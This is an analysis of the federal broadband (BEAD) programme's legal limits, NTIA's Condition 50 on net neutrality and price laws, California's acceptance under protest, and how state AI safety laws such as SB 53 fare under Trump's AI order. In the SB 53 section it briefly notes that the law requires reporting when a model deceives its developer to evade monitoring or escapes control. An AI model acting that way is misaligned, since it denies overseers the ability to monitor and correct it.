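NTIA has not published its legal reasoning, but the order cites the parts of the BEAD statute on approving states' plans and on permitted uses. The government would probably begin with the approval power. Congress made each state's money "subject to" NTIA's approval, and NTIA must decide whether a proposed use is "in the public interest", a very broad standard, and "effectuates the purposes" of the law. Congress also allowed for states to lose their money by providing for NTIA to reallocate the share of any state that fails to win approval. The formula therefore sets how much a state may apply for but does not guarantee that the state will get it.

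The states argue that NTIA must judge the "use of funds proposed", not the state proposing it. Suppose two states submit identical plans to spend $50 million each on upgrading their emergency call systems, a use that some members of Congress favour. One state makes AI developers publish safety plans and the other does not. If the upgrade is in the public interest in the second state, it is hard to see why it would not be in the first. NTIA could reject a plan because it costs too much or would not work. It could perhaps also consider a state law that would stop the upgrade from being finished, since that affects the use itself, but a law on AI safety plans has no such effect.

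McGrail makes a broader version of this argument, contending that if NTIA could refuse a state's whole allocation on policy grounds, it could override the formula that Congress chose. He has a professional interest in the outcome because he works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on AI risk, though he was previously an adviser at the Commerce Department. His argument about the formula is weaker than the one about proposed uses, because the reallocation provision shows that NTIA may sometimes refuse a state everything. The dispute is over which reasons justify a refusal, and the wording about the proposed use bears on that more directly.

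If NTIA carried out the order, the reallocation rule would also give states without AI laws a financial reason to stay out of the lawsuit, even if they disliked the precedent. Suppose $15 billion remains and the listed states are due 20 per cent of it, or $3 billion. NTIA would have to divide that $3 billion among the other states by the original formula, which would raise each state's share by a quarter. A state expecting $300 million would get $375 million.

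The government's case is weaker when a state proposes mapping, wiring apartment buildings or helping people afford devices, because Congress specifically allowed spending on these. Many of the newer ideas, such as emergency call systems and precision farming, would probably depend on the catch-all for uses that NTIA's head considers necessary. Roth could decide that none of them are necessary, but she would be on weaker ground if she approved an emergency call upgrade in one state and refused the same project in another because of an AI law. McGrail would limit the catch-all further, to uses resembling the connectivity projects listed before it, which is how McConnell read similar wording in the transport statutes.

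NTIA already seems to be claiming more freedom over the leftover money. Jeff Lopez, who runs New Mexico's broadband office, said the agency was holding the new construction round under a different legal authority from the main one. In the main round, states had to cover both "unserved" and "underserved" places. NTIA's *BEAD FAQs v23* (2026) defines an unserved location as one that cannot get reliable service with download speeds of at least 25 megabits per second and uploads of at least 3. Lopez thought the new round might leave out underserved places, which have somewhat faster connections but still fall short of the programme's standard. If states accept that NTIA may choose which places qualify for this money, the agency may argue that it can also choose which states qualify, though that would be a much larger step.

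### The claimed link between AI laws and broadband

Trump told NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD. The argument would be that AI gives people a reason to want fast internet, so state laws that hold back AI make the networks less valuable. Roth told the House subcommittee that AI and broadband have a "symbiotic relationship".

A rural clinic with fast internet can use AI tools that it could not use before, and this does make the network worth more. But a state's AI law would undermine its BEAD projects only if it reduced the use of AI in the places those projects serve by enough to make a subsidised network fail. NTIA has published no evidence of this. The problems state officials described in September were rising component prices, builders defaulting and changing federal maps. Bree Maki, who runs Minnesota's broadband office, was still waiting for NTIA to decide on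 waivers to help with higher costs.

The link is also weak because AI companies sell the same products across the country. If California's safety law slowed the development of a chatbot, people in rural Nebraska would be affected as much as people in rural California, so withholding money from California would not protect California's networks in particular. The government could reply that withholding the money is meant to persuade California to change its law, which would help networks everywhere. But then NTIA would be using broadband money to make national AI policy, and Congress did not mention AI in the BEAD statute.

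McGrail adds that the government's theory has no obvious limit. NTIA could equally refuse money to states with strict cryptocurrency laws, because cryptocurrency also uses the internet. A narrower condition would be easier to defend. If a state wanted to spend its money on AI tutoring software that its own AI law barred schools from using, NTIA could reasonably ask about that law before approving the plan. California's disputed net neutrality rules, which Neenan reports the state still wants to enforce, are also more closely linked to the grants, because they apply to the internet providers that build the networks.

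NTIA's explanation for the 2025 restructuring creates another difficulty for the government. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency told states to drop seven "non-statutory requirements" and said that such requirements had made the programme more complex and expensive. A condition on state AI laws would also be non-statutory. The government could argue that its condition would remove burdens, while the old ones had imposed them, but it would be hard to base that distinction on the BEAD statute.

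If a judge found the statute ambiguous, McGrail expects three principles to favour the states. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Courts have mostly applied this doctrine to regulation, and the government could argue that refusing a grant does not regulate anyone. The *Pennhurst* rule, that Congress must state grant conditions clearly, fits the dispute better because the Supreme Court made it for grants to states. Under the third principle, Congress must make its intention unmistakably clear to displace the states' traditional powers, such as consumer protection. The government could reply that a state can keep its AI law by giving up the money.

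The states' claim of coercion looks weaker. Bullock considers it arguable, but McGrail calculates that even the most exposed states would lose about 2 to 3 per cent of a year's spending. West Virginia's estimated share of the leftover money is about $570 million, or 2.8 per cent of its $20.4 billion budget. That is a large sum for a poor state, but it comes only once, and its share of the budget is well below the 10 per cent that troubled the Supreme Court in the Medicaid case.

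States have a better argument about timing. Under the notice rule, a state must be able to understand a condition when it accepts the money. NTIA committed all the BEAD money to the states in December 2024, a year before Trump signed the AI order, so states could argue that he changed the terms afterwards. The government would reply that the awards were subject to terms and conditions and that states knew they still needed approval to spend. The states have the better statutory case overall, because NTIA has power over proposed uses of the money and no one has shown how an AI safety law would affect one.

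### Getting a judge to decide

The government's main advantage is procedural. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states probably cannot use the arbitrary-and-capricious test that helped defeat the immigration conditions on transport money. Congress also sent all challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. That court must uphold a decision unless someone obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means, or the official was actually biased or corrupt or committed comparable misconduct, so a mistaken reading of the statute is not itself a ground for overturning a decision.

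Congress probably had a good reason for this rule, since broadband companies that lose contracts have a strong incentive to sue, and a few lawsuits could delay construction for years. The rule makes much less sense for a dispute over whether NTIA may influence state AI laws, which Congress probably did not have in mind when it created a broadband programme.

To get around the limit, states could argue, among other things, that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not made "under this section" of the statute, so the narrow test does not apply. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but in *NRC v. Texas*, a recent case about licensing nuclear waste storage, the Supreme Court stressed that such challenges should be rare and rejected one where Congress had provided another way to seek review. The government would say that review in Washington is that other way. States would answer that it is no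 real alternative, because a court limited to looking for fraud cannot consider their claim.

A constitutional claim might do better, since judges are reluctant to assume that Congress has barred courts from hearing one. States could argue that the condition violates the Spending Clause because the BEAD statute gave them no notice of it. To decide that, a judge would have to ask whether the statute authorises the condition, a question that the limit on review might otherwise keep out of court. This may be the states' most promising route, but the outcome is hard to predict because there is no precedent on BEAD.

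States could also sue over the list of onerous laws. Lutnick would publish it under a different statute, on NTIA's general powers, so the exemption for BEAD decisions may not cover it. A state could then argue that he had not explained why its law was onerous and another state's was not. The government would probably reply that the list is only an evaluation with no legal effect. That would be less convincing if NTIA's notice automatically made every state on the list ineligible.

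BEAD's special rules don't protect conditions that other agencies might add under section 5(b). If the Transportation Department offered states a rail grant on the condition that they not enforce their AI laws, states could challenge the condition under the ordinary law on agency decisions, in a court of their choosing, and use the transport ruling on immigration as a model. The broadband money is the largest sum that Trump identified, and its conditions would also be the hardest for states to challenge in court.

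That ruling would help less in a BEAD case, because it came from New England and a judge in Washington would not have to follow it.

### Holding up money without a decision

No state has sued on the ground that its withheld BEAD money depends on its AI laws, and for now NTIA has made no decision on that basis for a state to challenge. Suppose a state has $200 million left and wants to spend $50 million on digital literacy courses. In 2024 NTIA might have approved the courses as part of the state's initial proposal. In June 2025 it withdrew all such approvals and limited final proposals to construction. The state therefore has no plan it can ask NTIA to rule on, and NTIA has not refused anything.

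If the state sued over an AI condition, the government would answer, truthfully, that no such condition exists and that Roth has made no final decision. NTIA has not adopted a definition of "onerous", so the judge could not examine one or decide whether the state's law meets it. The state could argue that the threat is already affecting its choices, but courts usually want a definite act to review.

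Suing over the delay would also be difficult. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts order agencies to take required steps they have unreasonably delayed, but BEAD's exemption from the act probably removes that option. The state could cite the March 11 deadline that the department missed, but Trump set it in an executive order that expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it. The department faces no spending deadline that would force a decision, because Congress made the BEAD money available until spent.

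All 56 states and territories are waiting, including those without AI laws, so the delay does not look like a punishment for regulating AI. NTIA has given two other plausible reasons, caution about results and the uncertain cost of the new construction round. Still, the delay keeps the threat in place and untested. A state considering an AI bill cannot tell whether amending it would help, or how much money would be at stake by the time the list came out.

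Congress could end the uncertainty more directly than a court. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who questioned Roth about the notice in June, is a co-sponsor of a bill to repeal the AI order. She argued that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. Republicans have mostly pressed for the money, without opposing a condition on AI laws. Deb Fischer of Nebraska wants to use some of it for precision farming, and Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chairs the House subcommittee, supports spending some on emergency call systems. A long fight over the condition would delay those projects too, which gives Republicans their own reason to want NTIA to leave it out.

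## California and the broadband grant condition on net neutrality

NTIA has told states which internet laws they must stop enforcing, but not which AI laws would cost them broadband money. In November 2025, a month before Trump signed the AI order, the agency added Condition 50 to the terms of every BEAD award, so states could read the demand before deciding whether to take the money.

### What states promise

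Condition 50 mainly targets net neutrality laws and price limits. Net neutrality laws stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps, or charging for faster delivery. California passed one in 2018, after Verizon slowed firefighters' data service during a record wildfire, according to Community Networks, a website of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which favours community-owned networks. The best-known price limit is New York's Affordable Broadband Act, which requires large providers to offer low-income households a plan for about $20 a month. Federal appeals courts rejected the industry's challenges to the California law in 2022 and the New York law in 2024, so Condition 50 could give providers, by contract, the relief from such laws that the courts denied them.

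Under NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), a state promises not to enforce any law, regulation, order or contract requirement that "directly or indirectly regulates the rates, terms, and conditions" of broadband service. The promise also covers net neutrality rules, open access rules (which make a network's owner let competitors use it) and "other utility-style rules". The terms set no cut-off date, so the promise applies to future laws as well.

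The promise protects every company that receives BEAD money through the state, along with its affiliates, everywhere they operate in that state. If a company with two million city customers won $3 million to connect 500 rural homes, the state could not enforce a price limit for any of its customers, rural or urban. According to Dayen, most of California's money is due to go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX's Starlink, so the exemption would cover several of the state's biggest providers.

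The reported 14 years is the sum of two periods. A provider has four years to build its network once its grant is final, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth*. The federal government then keeps a legal interest in the network for ten years after the year in which the state closes out the grant. If California closed out a company's grant in 2030, it could not enforce its rules against that company until 2041. The promise lasts while a company has any BEAD grant in force, so a company that also won money in the new construction round could stay exempt longer.

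NTIA makes each state copy the promise word for word into its contract with every provider. *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), an NTIA memo to providers, calls the clause an "enforceable contractual right" and asks them to report any state that omits or changes it. Omitting or changing the clause puts the state's own award at risk. The contracts could also outlast the administration that required them, since a new president could not cancel them as easily as Biden withdrew the 2020 list of cities.

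### NTIA's reasons

Congress let NTIA issue the guidance needed for states to carry out BEAD projects in a "timely and effective manner". NTIA argues that net neutrality laws and price limits deter investment and raise operating costs, making projects less viable, especially in expensive areas. It applies the promise to a provider's whole business because costs elsewhere in the state could push the provider into default or lead it to raise prices for all its customers, including those on the subsidised network.

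NTIA offers more support for its claim that California's net neutrality law interferes with funded projects than anyone has offered for the link between AI laws and broadband. It cites three economic studies, one of which found that net neutrality rules significantly reduced investment in fibre across developed countries. But that study compared national rules, so it doesn't show that California's law would stop a provider from finishing a rural project. The companies in California's plan also applied for grants when the state already had the law, although some may have expected NTIA to exempt them. New York said its established providers were largely offering plans in line with its price law before the law took effect.

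The argument about default is stronger for a small rural company than for Comcast or AT&T, which are unlikely to abandon a project over the cost of a discount plan in Los Angeles. NTIA could have limited the promise to small providers, or to the places where BEAD pays for the network.

NTIA also argues that letting states regulate broadband prices would contradict Congress's intent, because Congress barred the agency from doing so. This is its weakest argument, because the provision it cites only bars reading the BEAD law as giving NTIA power over prices. Congress often denies a power to a federal agency and leaves it with the states.

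According to Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*, Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, saw no authority for overriding such state laws, particularly outside BEAD locations. She helped write the 2015 federal net neutrality rules, so she has a stake in the subject, but her distinction between BEAD locations and other places is sensible. NTIA can plausibly say that it needs some control over the terms of service on a network it funds, but it has a much weaker case for exempting service to the rest of a company's customers from state law.

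### California's choice

NTIA approved California's plan on July 17, 2026. The state's full allocation is $1.86 billion, of which $1.42 billion is for building networks to 270,571 homes and businesses. The plan covered 338,564 locations when the state submitted it in December, according to Fierce Network. NTIA sent formal notice of the award on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1 to accept it.

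The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) finalised the plan on September 17. In its draft resolution, the CPUC (2026) had proposed to run the programme in line with "legally applicable" federal and California law. That wording left room to argue later that Condition 50 was not legally applicable.

*Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reports that on October 21 the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, and its allies urged the state to refuse the money unless NTIA removed the condition. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the condition could cost Californians $5 billion to $16 billion in existing broadband benefits. The protections at stake included $20 plans for low-income customers, which state regulators secured when Verizon bought Frontier and when Charter merged with Cox.

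The CPUC's president, John Reynolds, accepted the award in a letter dated November 2. He wrote that the commission did not read the new terms as requiring California to stop enforcing its laws. He argued that the commission could not waive duties that state law imposes on it, or make promises for other California authorities that enforce the law. He also said the commission would sign contracts with providers only if it first resolved its disagreements with NTIA.

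The next day, an NTIA spokesperson replied that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement" (The Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026). In NTIA's view, the letter did not change anything. Two days later, the administration still gave little weight to the state's complaint that the terms were vague (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026).

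Accepting the money under protest was probably better for California than turning it down or accepting it silently. Turning it down would have left people in unconnected places without the money, and accepting silently would have made it harder to argue later that the state had never agreed to give up its laws. But the commission's refusal to sign contracts is holding up the projects it accepted the money for.

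### How other states responded

California was the last state to accept BEAD money, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026), so no state refused the money over Condition 50. The decision was easier for most other states, since few had a net neutrality law or a price limit to give up. Iowa accepted the November 2025 terms through an amendment to its award. The Arizona Commerce Authority (2026) wrote a model contract for providers that incorporates NTIA's terms "as subsequently or further updated", so later changes to the terms could apply to Arizona's contracts without a new negotiation.

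New York had the most direct conflict, because NTIA's ban on regulating prices plainly covers the state's Affordable Broadband Act. The state signed its agreement with NTIA anyway. On April 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul publicly promoted both BEAD and the act. NTIA appears to have begun circulating its memo to providers within days, according to a policy analyst at the broadband research group Benton Institute, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. New York had not yet signed contracts with providers at that point. A spokesperson for its broadband office said only that all providers must follow all applicable laws, including the act.

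In a separate section of the terms, NTIA tells states to make providers comply with "all applicable Federal, State, and local laws", and the word "applicable" may help New York. The state could argue that its price law still applies and that its providers have promised to obey it. NTIA would answer that Condition 50 deals specifically with price laws, and courts usually give a specific clause priority over a general one. New York has kept its position open without challenging NTIA directly, whereas California put its objection in writing.

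### Comparing a named condition with an undefined one

A state that objected to Condition 50 could at least read the clause, list the laws affected, estimate their value, and then decline the money or go to court. Public Knowledge could produce its estimate only because NTIA had named the kinds of law and the companies were also identified. Even the lowest figure in that estimate is about three and a half times the $1.42 billion award.

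That comparison leaves out who gains and who loses. The grant would help people in 270,571 places that lack good service, while the losses would fall mostly on customers who already have it. The estimate also comes from an opponent of the condition, and the losses would occur only if companies withdrew discounts or raised prices once the state stopped enforcing its rules. But a legislator could check and replace those assumptions.

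NTIA has put in writing what it demands of California for the $1.42 billion, but nobody has told the state which of its AI laws, if any, might cost it the remaining $440 million or so of its allocation.

California had already faced an unwritten demand. In 2025 Tasha Boerner, a member of the California Assembly, dropped a bill on affordable internet plans. She told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that NTIA had confirmed in a call that "explicit or implicit rate regulation would disqualify a state", according to Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California*. She had no published rule to compare with her bill or challenge in court. The rule NTIA later published covered price regulation much as she had described, so her caution was reasonable. But a written rule at the time would have let her consider alternatives, such as state-funded discounts, which would not obviously regulate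 prices.

Although the condition is written down, it is still demanding. When CMS scored states on their hospital laws, a state could keep its laws and lose a few million dollars a year. Under Condition 50, a state cannot give up part of the grant in exchange for enforcing its net neutrality law against BEAD providers. It must make the whole promise to receive any of the construction money, and the promise extends to laws and customers unrelated to the new networks. Still, the award is well under 1 per cent of California's yearly spending, so a claim of coercion would be weak.

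Some of NTIA's terms are clearer than others. The agency requires states to decide on broadband permits within 90 days, a deadline providers can check. It also promises providers protection from "unnecessarily duplicative or burdensome" permit requirements, but the memo includes no standard for deciding what is burdensome.

### What a dispute over enforcement would turn on

Suppose California signs a contract with a cable company in 2027, and two years later the state's attorney general sues the company for slowing a rival's video service. The company would cite the clause copied from Condition 50 and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

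California could cite its November 2026 letter, but the letter would be weak evidence against a contract the state signed later. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, told Ars Technica that the letter preserves California's arguments without changing the terms. The commission is therefore better protected while it refuses to sign. Until a company has a BEAD contract, the promise protects nobody. NTIA can respond by withholding the construction money, so each side can delay the other, which harms the people who need the networks.

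The judge would also have to decide whom the promise binds. The clause covers the state and "any agency, instrumentality, or subdivision thereof", which on its face includes the attorney general. The commission says it had no power to bind other authorities. If California law does not let a regulator agree not to enforce a statute that the legislature passed, the clause might not stop the attorney general, though the state could then be in breach of its contract. The promise concerns enforcement by the state and does not mention lawsuits by customers, who might still be able to sue where state law allows.

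Another dispute would be over which laws the clause covers. It would clearly cover a ban on slowing a rival's video, because NTIA's definition of a net neutrality rule mentions slowing traffic. The phrase "directly or indirectly regulates" is much broader. A general ban on misleading advertising affects the terms on which a company sells broadband, but NTIA justified the condition by objecting to laws that "specifically target" broadband. A judge who read the clause in light of that reason would probably exclude general consumer law. California also wants to keep its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require AT&T to offer basic telephone service to anyone in its territory. The state could say that these rules concern telephones, while AT&T might argue that they indirectly regulate broadband when both services use the same lines.

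California's broadest argument would be that NTIA had no power to demand the promise. NTIA's terms give the BEAD statute priority over every other document in the award, so the statute would override a condition that went beyond it. The company could reply that, whether or not NTIA was entitled to ask for the promise, the state made it in a contract and took the money. California would answer that it signed only because NTIA left it no other way to get the construction money.

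How the case reached court could matter as much as these arguments. If NTIA cancelled the award and California sued, the case would fall under the narrow review that Congress set for BEAD decisions. If a company used the clause as a defence against the attorney general, California could argue that the limits on suing NTIA did not apply, because the state would be enforcing its own law against a private company. A judge might then decide whether Condition 50 was lawful before any court in Washington had considered it.

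## What the threat does to state AI safety laws

California can see from Condition 50 that NTIA objects to its net neutrality law, but nobody has told the state whether its AI safety law would also cost it money. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws and face the same uncertainty.

### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that few companies can afford. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

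These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to reduce the risk and how they protect the model from theft. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

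California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

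Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses nearly the same definitions. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

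| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must register and pay fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

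The audit is the biggest difference. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company, show the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

### SB 53 under each test

Trump's order says the Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws must include two categories of law. One covers laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. SB 53 falls outside that category because it governs what a company publishes about its model and has no rules about the answers the model gives.

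The other category covers laws that "may compel" companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, and most of SB 53 consists of compelled disclosure. A free speech challenge would have some basis. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that deciding which risks count as catastrophic is also a matter of opinion. California could reply that each company writes its own framework, which describes its own safety practices, and may redact trade secrets. No court has settled the point, so an official who took "may" literally could list the law. An official who looked for a probable violation would have to consider each duty separately, because a confidential report that a model had caused a death would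 be much easier to defend than a published account of how the company judges risk.

Lutnick can also list any law he considers onerous and in conflict with Trump's policy of a minimally burdensome national framework. On a broad reading, SB 53 conflicts with that policy because it is a state law. On a narrower reading, it hardly conflicts, because California included several provisions that let it yield to federal requirements. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The state can also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own.

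Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, also allows Lutnick to identify state laws that promote AI innovation. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which depends on funding from the legislature. Lutnick could therefore reasonably list SB 53 both as onerous and as promoting innovation.

Under the AI Action Plan, agencies judge whether a state's rules may hinder the effectiveness of a particular award. California's SB 53 would not slow a broadband network or a hospital's trial of an AI tool. It could affect a federal grant that paid a large university there to train a model above the computing threshold, because the law, unlike New York's, doesn't exempt academic research. Few if any universities can afford training on that scale.

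Trump put compliance cost first among his complaints. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can meet the duty to report on each new model through the "system card" that developers commonly publish. If a company with revenue just over $500 million hired ten people at $300,000 each to do all the work, it would spend $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of its revenue. The share would be far smaller for the largest developers. Start-ups, the firms Trump said he was most worried about, mostly avoid these costs because of the revenue threshold.

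That estimate leaves out a less visible burden. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework may delay a release to keep a promise, or write vaguer promises. The legislature may have wanted the delay, but it is still a burden. HUD's 2004 definition of a housing barrier would have required an official to weigh that burden against the safety benefit, which is hard to measure when the benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

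An official could therefore list SB 53 or clear it without misreading the order. Illinois's law would do worse on cost because it requires audits, but the same on truthful outputs and the effectiveness of a grant.

Lawyers and reporters made different predictions about the list. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) expected it to target bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules. A Hogan Lovells lawyer quoted in S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) thought the most likely targets included Illinois's law on biometric data (such as fingerprints and face scans) and Colorado's law. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified four California laws that agencies might challenge, including one on pricing algorithms but not SB 53.

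### Requests to the Commerce Department

On February 19, 2026, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Lutnick to include Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the RAISE Act on the list, according to the Office of Congressman Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). The two called them "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent". Under the order, listing the laws would have made the two members' own states ineligible for the leftover broadband money.

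They said their list was not comprehensive, but their announcement did not mention SB 53. Hochul was about to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. If Lutnick had done exactly what they requested, New York would have lost its money while California kept its own, although the two states' laws impose much the same duties.

Legislators may have thought that child safety laws carried less risk. Trump's exception for them covers only the proposal to Congress, but several summaries of the order described it as a general exemption. Companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, became the busiest subject of state AI legislation in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14. Both Republican and Democratic states passed them. These laws require operators to tell users that a chatbot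 is not human. This is another compelled disclosure, so in theory the laws could fall into the same category as SB 53. Just after Trump signed the order, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) could not tell whether California's and New York's chatbot laws would be on the list.

### Fewer states, nearly as many laws

By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so those states passed more laws each, about 3.8 on average instead of 3.1. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, though it did not greatly reduce the number of laws.

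Legislative calendars explain much of the fall. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Arkansas devotes its even-year session mainly to the budget. The Markup named Texas, Montana and Arkansas among the states that passed the most AI laws in 2025. The calendar therefore probably accounts for at least three of the ten missing states, and perhaps five.

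The legislative calendar also distorts a comparison by money, making it look as if states with more to lose held back. States that had passed an AI law by July had an average BEAD allocation of $742 million, and the others had $921 million. But the second group included Texas, with $3.3 billion, which had no regular session, and California, with $1.86 billion, which enacted its AI laws later in the year. Moving California to the first group and leaving Texas out gives about $780 million for states with new AI laws and $745 million for those without. (Brennen, who moved only California, appears to have switched the labels on the two averages.) This comparison shows no sign that the money held states back, though it is rough because the order threatens only the leftover part of each allocation. Brennen found no simple pattern by money or party.

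States also kept introducing AI bills. Nearly every state with an active session in 2026 introduced AI legislation, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). CCIA wants a single national approach, so it has a reason to stress how much states are doing, and its announcement gives no total for laws passed. Introducing a bill also doesn't put a state's broadband money at risk, so the number introduced is weak evidence of whether the threat worked.

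Counts of state AI laws vary widely by source. For the whole of 2025, Brennen's centre found 159, the tracking firm MultiState found 145 and a campaign group, the Transparency Coalition, found just over 70. Comparing one group's figure with another's can't show whether the number of laws has fallen, which is why Brennen's comparison of two Julys is the most useful one available.

The threat may have affected the subjects of the laws more than their number. Many of the new laws concern child safety and data centres, which Trump told his advisers to leave to the states when they drafted a proposal for Congress. Legislators would probably have taken up both subjects anyway, as Brennen acknowledges. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump attacked, almost disappeared. A few states also considered safety laws like California's, but by July only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut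 adopted only the whistleblower protection.

### Safety laws signed after the order

Newsom signed California's SB 53 ten weeks before the order, so it is not evidence of whether the threat works. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, but Hochul signed it eight days after the order. The second chamber passed the amendments to it on March 11, 2026, the day Lutnick's list was due. Illinois passed its law entirely under the threat, and that law is the strictest of the three.

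Hochul did weaken New York's law. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which would explain them even without the threat to broadband money.

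The history of the audit rule also suggests that other forces mattered more than the threat. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed the requirement before Trump issued the order. An audit requirement also failed in New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois adopted one seven months after the order.

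### Colorado's retreat

Colorado looks most like a state that gave in. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the law that Trump had criticised by name. The legislature left out bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, mainly requires companies to document automated decision tools and tell consumers when they use them.

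The federal lawsuit probably influenced what the legislators removed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that in April the state's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might rewrite the law.

But Colorado officials had wanted to change the law for two years. Polis invited revisions when he signed it in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, according to LexBlog. Companies had complained about the law's cost, and some people in the industry warned that technology firms would avoid doing business in the state (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). Polis had also supported the ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out. There is no sign that broadband money played a part.

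Colorado still can't be sure it is off the list. The order covers "existing" laws, so the state's old law should no longer count, but its new law also requires disclosures.

### Looking for a bill that died over the money

The best evidence that the threat discourages state AI laws would be an AI bill that legislators dropped or weakened while citing the broadband money. Brennen names no such bill, and neither the Colorado rewrite nor the changes to the RAISE Act qualifies. The nearest example is Boerner's California bill on affordable internet plans, which she dropped after NTIA's warning, but that bill didn't concern AI.

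The lack of an example is only weak evidence that the threat has no effect, because most bills die without anyone explaining why, and a legislator who expects trouble may never file one. Howell could measure the effect of Race to the Top by counting the states that adopted the policies it rewarded, which the Education Department had published. Without a similar list of onerous laws, researchers cannot count the states that avoided them.

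So far, the threat does not appear to have stopped states from passing AI laws, including strict safety laws, though it may have pushed some towards subjects less likely to trigger it.

### Why poorer states may yield sooner

If the threat becomes more credible, poorer states will probably give way first. Bullock quotes two commentators who argued during the 2025 Senate fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". West Virginia's estimated share of the leftover money is $570 million, or about $320 per resident, compared with roughly $440 million, or about $11 per resident, for California.

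Political incentives have the same effect. Bullock expects leaders in strongly Democratic states to gain from fighting Trump over popular AI laws, even at some cost, and leaders in Republican states to prefer to avoid a conflict. By July 2026, though, 61 per cent of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law that year, close to the 69 per cent of those under full Democratic control.

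A small state would also give up less by dropping a safety law. People in West Virginia can read a safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy California, so a West Virginia law requiring the same document would add little. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York together make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are therefore unlikely to withdraw from all three to avoid the rules.

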